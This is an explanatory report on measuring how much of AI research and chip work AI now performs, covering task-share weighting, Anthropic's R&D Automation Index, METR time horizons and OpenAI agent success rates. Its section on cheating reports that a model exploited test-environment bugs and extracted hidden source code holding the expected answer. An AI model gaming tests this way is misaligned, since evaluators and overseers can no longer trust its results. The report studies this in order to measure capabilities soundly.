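# When AI does a large share of AI research and chip manufacturing: thresholds and measurement

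## The work that makes AI more capable, and what a share of it could mean

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering used to develop and improve AI systems, from inventing a training method to debugging the code that runs it. Until a few years ago, people did almost all of this work, using ordinary software tools. AI systems now do some of it, so each generation of models does part of the work of producing the next. When Alphabet reported its results for the end of 2025, it said AI generated 50% of Google's new code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of how widely developers have adopted such tools.

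Half of the code is a large share of one activity among many, and code helps only through the experiments that people run with it. "AI does a large share of the work" has at least five meanings, and a single workplace can score high on one of them and near zero on another.

### From research idea to working chip

AI systems become more capable through a capability chain of five activities: algorithmic research, data and training work, chip design, chip manufacturing and the building of computing capacity. The first two happen mostly at AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers there look for algorithms that get more ability out of the same hardware, while engineers assemble data and run the training that produces a working model. Companies like NVIDIA design the chips, turning a specification into a detailed layout. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints such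 layouts onto silicon in its factories, or fabs, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Finally, builders, electricians and technicians put the finished chips into data centres, and the researchers at the start of the chain use the resulting computing power.

Capability-driving labour is work, done by people or AI, that makes later AI systems more capable. Much of the work at AI companies does not fit this definition. Chan and colleagues' proposed count of AI researchers excludes staff who build products on existing models, as well as business, marketing and legal staff. Similarly, an AI that answers customers' emails may save a developer a lot of money without improving its next model.

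They divide AI R&D into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and decide which to test. They then design an experiment, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but in a large training run someone has to spread the job over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in. Finally, researchers analyze the results, which suggest the next ideas. AI can contribute at any of these stages, including the first. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts.

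The stages of a research project take very unequal amounts of time. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers, whose descriptions suggested that hypotheses and planning take little of a project's time, while coding and debugging take a great deal, even for senior people. The researchers described both kinds of work as crucial. The sample is small and ageing, but the imbalance matters for measuring AI's share of research, because an AI that took over the coding would account for a great many of the hours without deciding what to try.

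### Three feedback loops

Progress at any link of the chain can feed back into AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sorts this feedback into three loops. In each, AI does work that leads to more capable AI, which then does the work better.

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Who does it now | Main time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improving algorithms, data and fine-tuning | AI developers | About 3 months to train a leading model; much less for improvements made after training |
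| Chip technology | The thinking behind better chips | R&D staff at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies | Many months to bring new technology into fabs and print a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running fabs, with robots | The wider industrial supply chain | Years to build new fabs |

They expect automation to arrive in the order shown in the table. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers can study their own workflows and generate their own training data. Chip R&D also consists largely of thinking, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies outside the AI industry, the tasks vary more, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Automating chip production would require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

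Lags also differ within each loop. A fab can start printing a new chip design within weeks. An improvement to ASML's machines takes longer, because ASML has to build it into a machine and the fab has to install that machine before using it to make chips. Even a new chip design takes time to have much effect, because the fab has to print many of the new chips. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues infer that printing as many chips as already exist would take roughly a year. A developer could shorten the wait by giving its largest training runs a bigger share of the new chips.

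Automating a loop gives an initial speed-up, but progress then keeps accelerating only if doubling the input more than doubles the output. Estimates from March 2025 put the odds of this at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. These are judgements with wide ranges, but they are a reason to take the hardware links seriously, because chip production is probably the last loop AI will enter and looks the most able to sustain itself. A claim about AI's share of the work should therefore name the link it refers to, since the share in software could be high for years while the share in fab construction stays close to zero.

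### Labour, computing power and older automation

Economists distinguish labour, the work itself, from capital, the equipment used to do it. Computing power is the main capital of AI R&D, but it blurs this distinction. Researchers use it to train models and run experiments, and now also to run AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, for work that a colleague would have done. Both uses are billed in the same way, so Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power a developer devotes to its internal coding and research agents.

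AI can improve faster without contributing more of the work. For example, a developer might buy twice as many chips and train a larger model with the same staff and methods.

Older automation causes a similar difficulty. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can execute. If we counted instructions, compilers would have done almost all programming for decades. However, compilers follow rules that people wrote for one fixed job, while current AI systems learn from data and accept many kinds of tasks in ordinary language. Few programmers today would list translation into machine code as one of their tasks, and people could likewise stop counting the work that AI is taking over. Chan and colleagues warn that a gain may go unreported once researchers stop thinking of the task as part of their job. New tasks also appear, such as reading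 an agent's logs.

So a share has to be measured against a reference date and a list of the tasks as people did them then. If the date is just before AI agents came into use, compilers, chip-layout software and factory machinery count as part of the baseline, and the share measures only what AI has added.

### Five readings of "a large share"

The most literal reading is the task share, which is the fraction of tasks on a list that AI performs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty such tasks. The share depends heavily on whether tasks are weighted equally or by the hours they take, the pay they attract or their importance. Judging by Owen's interviews, coding would dominate the total if tasks were weighted by hours, and choosing ideas would count for more if they were weighted by importance.

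A stricter count includes only work that AI completes unaided, from the request to the finished result, and it can be much lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Staff told its researchers that R&D there advanced mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, similarly says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

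Uplift is how many times more a person gets done in the same period with AI than without it, regardless of how the work is divided between them. Estimates of uplift depend on whether a survey measures speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, while the median estimates of the change in the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the speed estimate to be higher than the value estimates. One likely reason is that AI makes it easy to do tasks that people would otherwise have skipped.

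Acceleration is the rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Anthropic defines it this way in its safety policy, where a doubling means two years of baseline progress in one year. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company also says in the policy that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity.

The remaining reading is AI's cost share, the fraction of total spending on an activity that goes to AI. This measures what a company pays for AI, which may be far from what the company would lose without AI, since a cheap input can be indispensable.

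### One team, five answers

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a research team's agent writes all of the code while people choose every experiment. Before the team had the agent, each researcher spent 4 hours of a 40-hour week choosing experiments, 24 writing and debugging code, 4 running experiments and 8 on analysis. Each researcher now spends 4 hours reading the agent's code instead of 24 writing and debugging their own.

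The agent's task share is 60% when weighted by hours (24 out of 40) and 25% when counted by kinds of work (one in four). The share completed unaided is zero, because a person checks all of the code before it runs. A round of work that took 40 hours now takes 20, so the uplift is 2.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how much computing power is available. If the team was already using all it could get, twice as many experiments will be ready to run, but they will queue for the same chips, and the acceleration will be close to 1, which means no change. Suppose the team spends $5 million a year on wages, $14 million on computing power for experiments and $1 million on running the agent. AI's cost share is then 5%. Adding the agent has raised total computing power from 74% of the budget to 75%, a change that is easy to overlook in the accounts.

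Real figures from Anthropic vary in much the same way. Its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this does not mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still derives an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be; some of his colleagues disagree. By October, staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls on Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores showed Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95%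 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The 12 and the 1.9 could still differ with better polling, because a person's output and a company's rate of progress are different quantities.

Different readings of "a share" can also be met at different times if there is a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the total however much the rest grows. AI might do nearly everything in AI R&D while progress is still limited by one activity that needs people, such as setting the direction of research. Chan and colleagues observe that measures of automation would then be high without a matching acceleration in progress. If AI later took over that last activity, progress could jump while the measures hardly changed.

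### Why anyone wants a threshold

Forecasters want a threshold so that they can find out who was right. Owen notes that researchers' predictions of when AI will do all of an AI researcher's tasks have ranged from years to centuries, and his own interviewees answered in different units. Two expected that within five years agents would implement experiments from a plain description, which might automate half or more of their work, judging by how they said they spent their time. Another called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Automating half of the hours would double productivity if everything else stayed the same, so these people did disagree. But the disagreement is clear only after converting their answers to the same units, and nobody can score either forecast without first settling what to measure.

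Without a direct measure, forecasters have extended the trends that were easiest to plot, such as computing power or the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI proposed its task list partly to show which parts of the job those trends miss. Even a better measure would not settle where to set the threshold. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress starts when adding 1% more AI workers speeds up research by a tenth as much as adding 1% more people, though they describe that choice as arbitrary.

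AI developers can use a threshold more practically, by committing in advance to have safety measures, which take time and money, ready when AI reaches it. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. She argues for such measures because, when each model helps produce the next one sooner, people have less time to check that the new model is safe before it is used in AI development.

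The choice of reading matters when commitments depend on it. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for acceleration, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Under its policy, a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but the company does not think its newest released model is close to that, Zinner reports. A rule that applied once AI wrote half of all new code would have covered Google the winter before.

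## Counting the tasks that AI performs

A task share covers the whole research job instead of the code alone. To calculate one, somebody lists the tasks, rates how much of each AI does, decides how much each task counts and adds up the result. If task i has weight w_i and rating r_i, and L is the lowest rating that counts as AI performing the task, then:

task share = (sum of w_i over tasks with r_i ≥ L) ÷ (sum of w_i over all tasks)

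The arithmetic is simple, but it requires choosing a list of tasks, the cut-off L and the weights. Each of these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points, even if the work at the company stays the same.

### Making the list

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks in each. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that this covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so rating it would reveal very little.

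Epoch AI's alternative, from June 2026, covers AI R&D alone. Its staff compiled over sixty tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", has three subcategories: monitoring training and evaluation runs to catch and fix problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Some tasks in other categories are as small as writing a memo on the main findings of a piece of work, or deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training.

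The compilers split a task if AI would plausibly take over two parts of it at very different times. They also went into more detail on tasks that require "taste", meaning a researcher's judgement of what is worth trying, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development instead, but writing experiment code would then have appeared under every stage.

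Some tasks on the list, such as keeping a chatbot online for customers, do not advance AI capabilities. A share meant to track how much of the work of building AI that AI itself does should exclude these tasks or give them a low weight.

### Rating each task

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. The table gives its levels, with watching a training run as an invented illustration.

| Level | What AI does | Watching a training run |
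|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts and restarts the run when it fails |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives, and reviews everything | AI writes a script to plot the run's progress, and the engineer checks it |
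| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer has AI search the logs for a fault, then decides what to try |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, AI finds a fault and prepares a fix, which the engineer approves |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the task with little or no human involvement | AI fixes the fault, and the engineer may never hear of it |

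The scale combines how much of the work AI does with how closely people supervise it, and these can change separately. If an engineer who used to approve every step of a repair now approves only the finished repair, the task moves from "collaborates" towards "leads", even if the model hasn't changed. Likewise, a company's ratings could fall while its models improved if it tightened its controls after an accident. The scale therefore measures how people use AI at work, which depends on trust and company rules as well as on the AI's ability.

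Epoch AI's staff based the first ratings on their own view of what current systems do, and call the exercise quite subjective. They hoped developers would use the list to survey their researchers or classify records of AI use. Anthropic adopted the scale three months later.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index. The post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see how much AI, rather than people, is building its next version. The post also covers the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power.

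The index draws on records that people and AI leave as they work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, these include messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and other documentation. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July 2026, and that an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic's models also made the ratings.

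Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was above the three lowest levels, at "collaborates" or higher, and none of it was autonomous. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves between 64% and 74% at exactly "collaborates", where a person still directs the work closely and makes the decisions.

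These figures are easy to misread. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that Claude "drives" more than a quarter of the work and also collaborates on about 90% of it. This makes the two figures sound separate, but the 26% is part of the 90%. "Drives" is also too strong, because under Epoch AI's definition of "leads", a person makes the request, corrects the work as it proceeds and approves the result. By that definition, Claude could lead every task in the company even if people chose all of them.

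Level 5, the top of Epoch AI's scale, allows "little or no" human involvement in a given task, so involvement need not be zero. As Mint describes Anthropic's use of this level, an autonomous system would identify a problem, work out what needs doing, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. An agent that reliably finished whatever task people gave it would not meet that description, because a person would have found the problem.

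Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to coordinate the pace of their work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a later disclosure from December, gives the company's curve for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. The curve tracks how good the models are, and it would look the same whether people or AI had done the work.

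### From under 1% to 26% in six months

A rise this steep could come from a sudden change in how Anthropic works, or from a gradual change that happened to move many tasks past the same threshold. As an example of the gradual case, suppose a company has many tasks of equal size. In February, AI does between 20% and 50% of the steps in each task, with the tasks spread evenly over that range. A rater marks a task as "leads" once AI does more than half of the steps. Every six months, AI's share of each task grows by 10 percentage points.

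The share of tasks at "leads" is zero in February, a third in August, two-thirds the following February and 100% the August after that. Over those eighteen months, the average part of a task that AI does grows at a constant pace from 35% to 65%. Anyone who looked only at the share would see no progress at first, then a surge, and would think the process was complete by the end, although people still do 35% of the steps.

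Anthropic's index probably contains some of this effect, since so much of the work is at the level just below the cut-off. If all the work that reached "leads" had been at "collaborates" in February, the average rating rose by only about a quarter of one level. But an average treats the step from 3 to 4 as the same size as the step from 0 to 1, and nothing in the definitions supports that. The step to "leads" may well matter more than the earlier ones, because a person can then hand over most of a job and turn to something else. It would be safest to publish the share of work at every level, which would show how much is just below a cut-off before it crosses.

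### Claude as the rater

The most obvious weakness of the index is that a model judges work done by the same family of models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the difficulties Anthropic acknowledges, along with the lack of a standard method. A person could not have rated 15,000 tasks quickly, so the practical alternative to using a model was a much smaller sample.

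If 70% of the work truly belonged at "collaborates" and a biased rater marked a tenth of it one level too high, the share at "leads" would rise by 7 percentage points. But the same bias would also have inflated the February figure, which was under 1%. Any constant error of this kind must therefore be very small, unless little work had reached "collaborates" by February.

Errors that grow over time are harder to rule out. Agents leave detailed logs, while two researchers who settle the direction of a project over lunch may leave no record. Agents probably wrote more of the company's records in August than in February, so the later records would show more of AI's part in the work and less of people's. Replacing the rating model with a newer one between the two dates could also shift the results. Anthropic could test for that by having one model rate both months, and people could rate a random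 sample without seeing the model's answers.

It did check another of its measurements in this way, the division of computing power between safety and other research. TecnoAndroid reports that people reviewed 14% of about 10,000 computing sessions, and their results differed from the automatic ones by one or two percentage points. That is encouraging, but it is probably easier to tell from a record what a computing job was for than who led a piece of research.

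In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The index improves on the survey on the first two points by covering thousands of pieces of work and using six defined levels. Calibration is still a problem, because a model can misjudge who led a task, as staff can.

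METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI R&D before automating all of it. Epoch AI likewise notes that AI-driven progress could take off well before full automation. A company could therefore change greatly while the "autonomous" row of the table stayed at zero.

To address doubts about its own figures, Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who will monitor measures like this one with access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. But evaluators can vouch for a number without being able to give readers the means to verify it, as METR's separate study of the company that autumn shows. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder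 Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reports. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Still, staff told METR that AI worked mainly as an assistant, which is consistent with an index in which people closely direct most of the work.

### The same work at 60%, 20% and 11%

News reports describe the index as a share of Anthropic's "work", but neither Raj nor TecnoAndroid explains how much each piece of work counts toward the index.

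A hypothetical team has ten tasks that took 100 hours a week before AI. AI now leads six of them: plotting results, formatting data, writing tests, restarting failed jobs, summarizing papers and drafting memos. These six used to take junior staff a total of 20 hours, at $50 an hour. Senior researchers spend the other 80 hours, at $100 an hour, choosing experiments, designing training methods, diagnosing unfamiliar failures and interpreting results.

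| Weighting | The six tasks AI leads | All ten tasks | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Hours | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Pay | $1,000 | $9,000 | 11% |

All three figures are correct. The first measures how many kinds of work AI can lead, the second how much staff time that work used to take, and the third how much of the wage bill went on it. A rule that took effect at a task share of 50% would apply to this team under the first weighting, but the team would be well below the threshold under the other two.

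AI's share by number of tasks also depends on how finely the list is divided. Splitting "choosing experiments" into four separate decisions would give the team thirteen tasks and lower AI's share from 60% to 46%, but the shares by hours and pay would stay the same. Epoch AI's list goes into more detail on tasks that require taste, which probably lowers AI's share by number, since people still make most of those judgements. The extra detail is useful for that reason, but it doesn't justify giving every entry equal weight.

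Hours are a more reliable way to weight tasks, and companies could measure them by tracking how researchers allocate their time, as Chan and colleagues propose. However, the hours have to come from before AI took over the tasks, because with current hours, AI's share would look smaller the more time it saved. Suppose people now spend 2 hours a week checking the six tasks that AI leads, while the senior staff still spend 80 on theirs. The AI-led tasks then take up 2 of the team's 82 hours, so current hours would put AI's share at 2.4%.

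A count of tasks taken from current work records has the opposite fault. When a task takes less effort, people ask for it more often. If the team used to do each of its ten tasks once a week, and AI now does six of them ten times as often, AI will lead 60 of the 64 pieces of work recorded each week, or 94%, although it still does only six of the ten tasks. In Anthropic's index, if each piece of work counted once and the pieces Claude led were half as long as the others on average, Claude's 26% share by number would be only about 15% by hours.

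Pay is a rough guide to how much an employer values a task, but one researcher may do all ten tasks at the same hourly rate. Weighting tasks by pay works only when different people specialize in different tasks, as on the imaginary team.

Most readers would like to weight tasks by importance, but importance has no natural unit. Restarting a failed computing job takes minutes, yet thousands of expensive chips may sit idle until somebody does it. One approach is to ask experts how important each task is to an occupation. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 used a version of this approach for the wider economy, calculating how much of each occupation Claude could perform by weighting tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them. Including success rates changed the results, though Claude could still do large parts of a few occupations, such as data entry keyer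 and database architect. But averaging by importance assumes that strength in one task can make up for weakness in another, which is false when each task depends on the others.

### Tasks that appear and vanish

A fixed list of tasks becomes less accurate as AI spreads, partly because some tasks disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo summarizing a project's main points, which people write for one another but AI systems may not need if they can exchange results another way. Suppose the memo took a person 5 of a team's 100 hours, and AI already led another 20. If the memo becomes unnecessary, dropping it from the list makes AI's share 20 of 95 hours, or 21%, while counting it as work that AI has taken over makes the share 25%. The second method seems fairer when AI is the reason nobody needs the memo, but someone has to judge that case by case.

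People do other tasks only because AI is available, and many are things they had always meant to do. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, the company's study of its own staff, found that engineers were doing work they had previously neglected, and that 27% of the work staff did with Claude's help would not have happened otherwise. That 27% included fixes for small annoyances, exploratory projects and nice-to-have tools. Such work can be useful, but AI has not taken it over from anyone.

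Including new work changes AI's share of the tasks. If AI leads 20 of a team's original 100 hours of work and also does new work that would have taken the team 10 hours, its share is 20% of the old list and 27% of the new one (30 out of 110). Statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation, since the goods people buy keep changing. They price a fixed basket of goods for a time and then update it, comparing the old and new baskets in a period when they have data for both. Researchers could measure AI's task share the same way, reporting one figure for the original tasks and another for the current ones.

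Anthropic compared people's work with a basket of tasks from January 2026 and found no increase in wholly new tasks, TecnoAndroid reports. This is evidence against the suspicion that people take up new kinds of work as fast as AI takes over the old kinds, which would make a fixed list of tasks overstate AI's share. But the comparison covers only about half a year, and the result could depend on how broad the categories are. For example, a classifier might classify "reading an agent's logs" as "debugging" rather than as a new task.

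More seriously, AI might make progress through methods that no human researcher uses. Epoch AI admits that a list of tasks based on how people work today would then miss the important work. A share calculated from that list could still be accurate for the tasks on it but leave out the work that produced better models.

### Why the share of code is a weaker measure

Developers more often publish the share of their code that AI writes, because software can count it automatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Headlines differ even on this simple figure. The Next Web's is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's gives over 90%.

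The share of code that AI writes is a task share that gives all the weight to writing code and counts every line equally. Choosing an experiment has no weight unless somebody writes code to do it. A thousand lines of routine tests count a thousand times as much as the one changed line that makes a training run work.

AI's share of code can also rise without AI replacing any human effort. If people write 100 lines a day and AI adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 80% but people still write as much as before. This may be close to what happened at Anthropic, where the amount of code each contributor merges per day rose eightfold. With that increase, people were writing 1.6 times as much code as before if AI's share was 80%, but only 0.8 times as much if it was 90%.

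Counting the code that AI writes also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The sample was drawn from users of Anthropic's coding tool in general, and AI researchers may work differently. But a similar division of labour at Anthropic would explain how Claude could write over 80% of the company's code in May and lead only 26% of its R&D in August.

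Code written by AI also creates work for people. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. A task list would include this growing review work, but a measure of AI's share of code does not. As AI writes more code, its share of the code could therefore rise while its share of current work falls, because people spend more hours checking what it wrote.

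## Measuring what AI completes without help

If people spend more and more time checking AI output, it matters how much of that output would have been right without the checking. An AI system completes a task unassisted if a person makes a request, nobody steers or corrects the system while it works, and the result is what the person asked for. This is stricter than Epoch AI's "leads" rating, which lets a supervisor correct the work along the way. For example, an agent that repairs a crashed training run on request has completed the task unassisted, but if an engineer has to tell it halfway through which log file to read, it earns only the "leads" rating.

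If a person must approve code before the agent can run it, the approval counts as help, because the work can't continue without it. Inspecting the finished result doesn't count as help, but whether the agent was worth using can depend on how much time the inspection takes.

Evaluators can measure what AI completes without help by giving it test tasks that people have already been timed on. A company can also review records of the tasks its staff gave to agents and judge how each one ended. Both methods produce a success rate, which is the fraction of attempted tasks that AI completes. A 50% success rate does not mean that AI does half of the work.

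### Tests with known human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure based on tests. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model itself may need only a few minutes.

METR first times people with relevant expertise on each task. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and H is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form:

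chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^b)

b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half for any b. If b is 1 and H is 4 hours, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only 1 hour.

OpenAI's o3, one of the best models when the paper came out, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These figures come mostly from software and research tasks. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen.

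### Running out of hard tasks

To find where a model's success drops to one half, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The test version METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people 8 hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month, solved some of the hardest. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this left it unclear whether progress had sped up or the estimate was noisy.

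With so few informative tasks, the estimates also depend more on the statistical model. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can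 finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A longer horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence of how much an AI could do alone in a job that depends on judgement.

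### When a model cheats

Even an accurately timed task gives a misleading result if the model cheats. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

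| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the gap comes entirely from how METR scores the same set of attempts. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

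Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for measuring AI's share of the work, because someone who asks for a working program and gets one that only passes the tests still has to write the program. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly, so the rule can understate the model's capabilities. METR also thinks that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. If so, better instructions could raise a score without any change to the model.

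### OpenAI's records of real work

Records of real work avoid the need to invent hard enough tasks, since researchers supply new ones every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), in which the company said it had built an automated "research intern", described how often coding agents succeeded at tasks from its researchers. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

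An AI agent classified the tasks by outcome, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI grouped the remaining tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Unlike METR's tests, this method doesn't time people doing the same tasks.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but many of the successes involved help. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates for what agents complete on their own:

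| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. The rate for monitoring may be so high partly because an agent watching a healthy run can succeed by leaving it alone.

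These differences make the rise since March harder to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If a fifth of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, the average success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to half of the tasks, the average rises to 52%, although the agents are no better at either job. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. Its September report also showed that the use of agents for monitoring and technical help had grown notably since January, and these two kinds of work had the highest success rates in November.

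There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers give harder problems to agents they trust more. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this bias, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If OpenAI published the March rates for each kind of work next to the October ones, readers could see how much the agents themselves had improved.

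Excluding uncertain outcomes may be a bigger problem. If 40 of 100 delegated tasks had an uncertain outcome and agents completed 46% of the other 60, the success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Tasks that depend on judgement probably have uncertain outcomes more often than tasks like restarting a failed job, so the published rate may describe the easier part of the work.

### A week on tests, a few hours at work

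METR's tests suggest that the best models can complete tasks that would take a person a week half of the time, yet OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI by relying on tests. He estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The task lengths he estimates from test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

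Some of this gap may come from how the two methods estimate human time. METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, that difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

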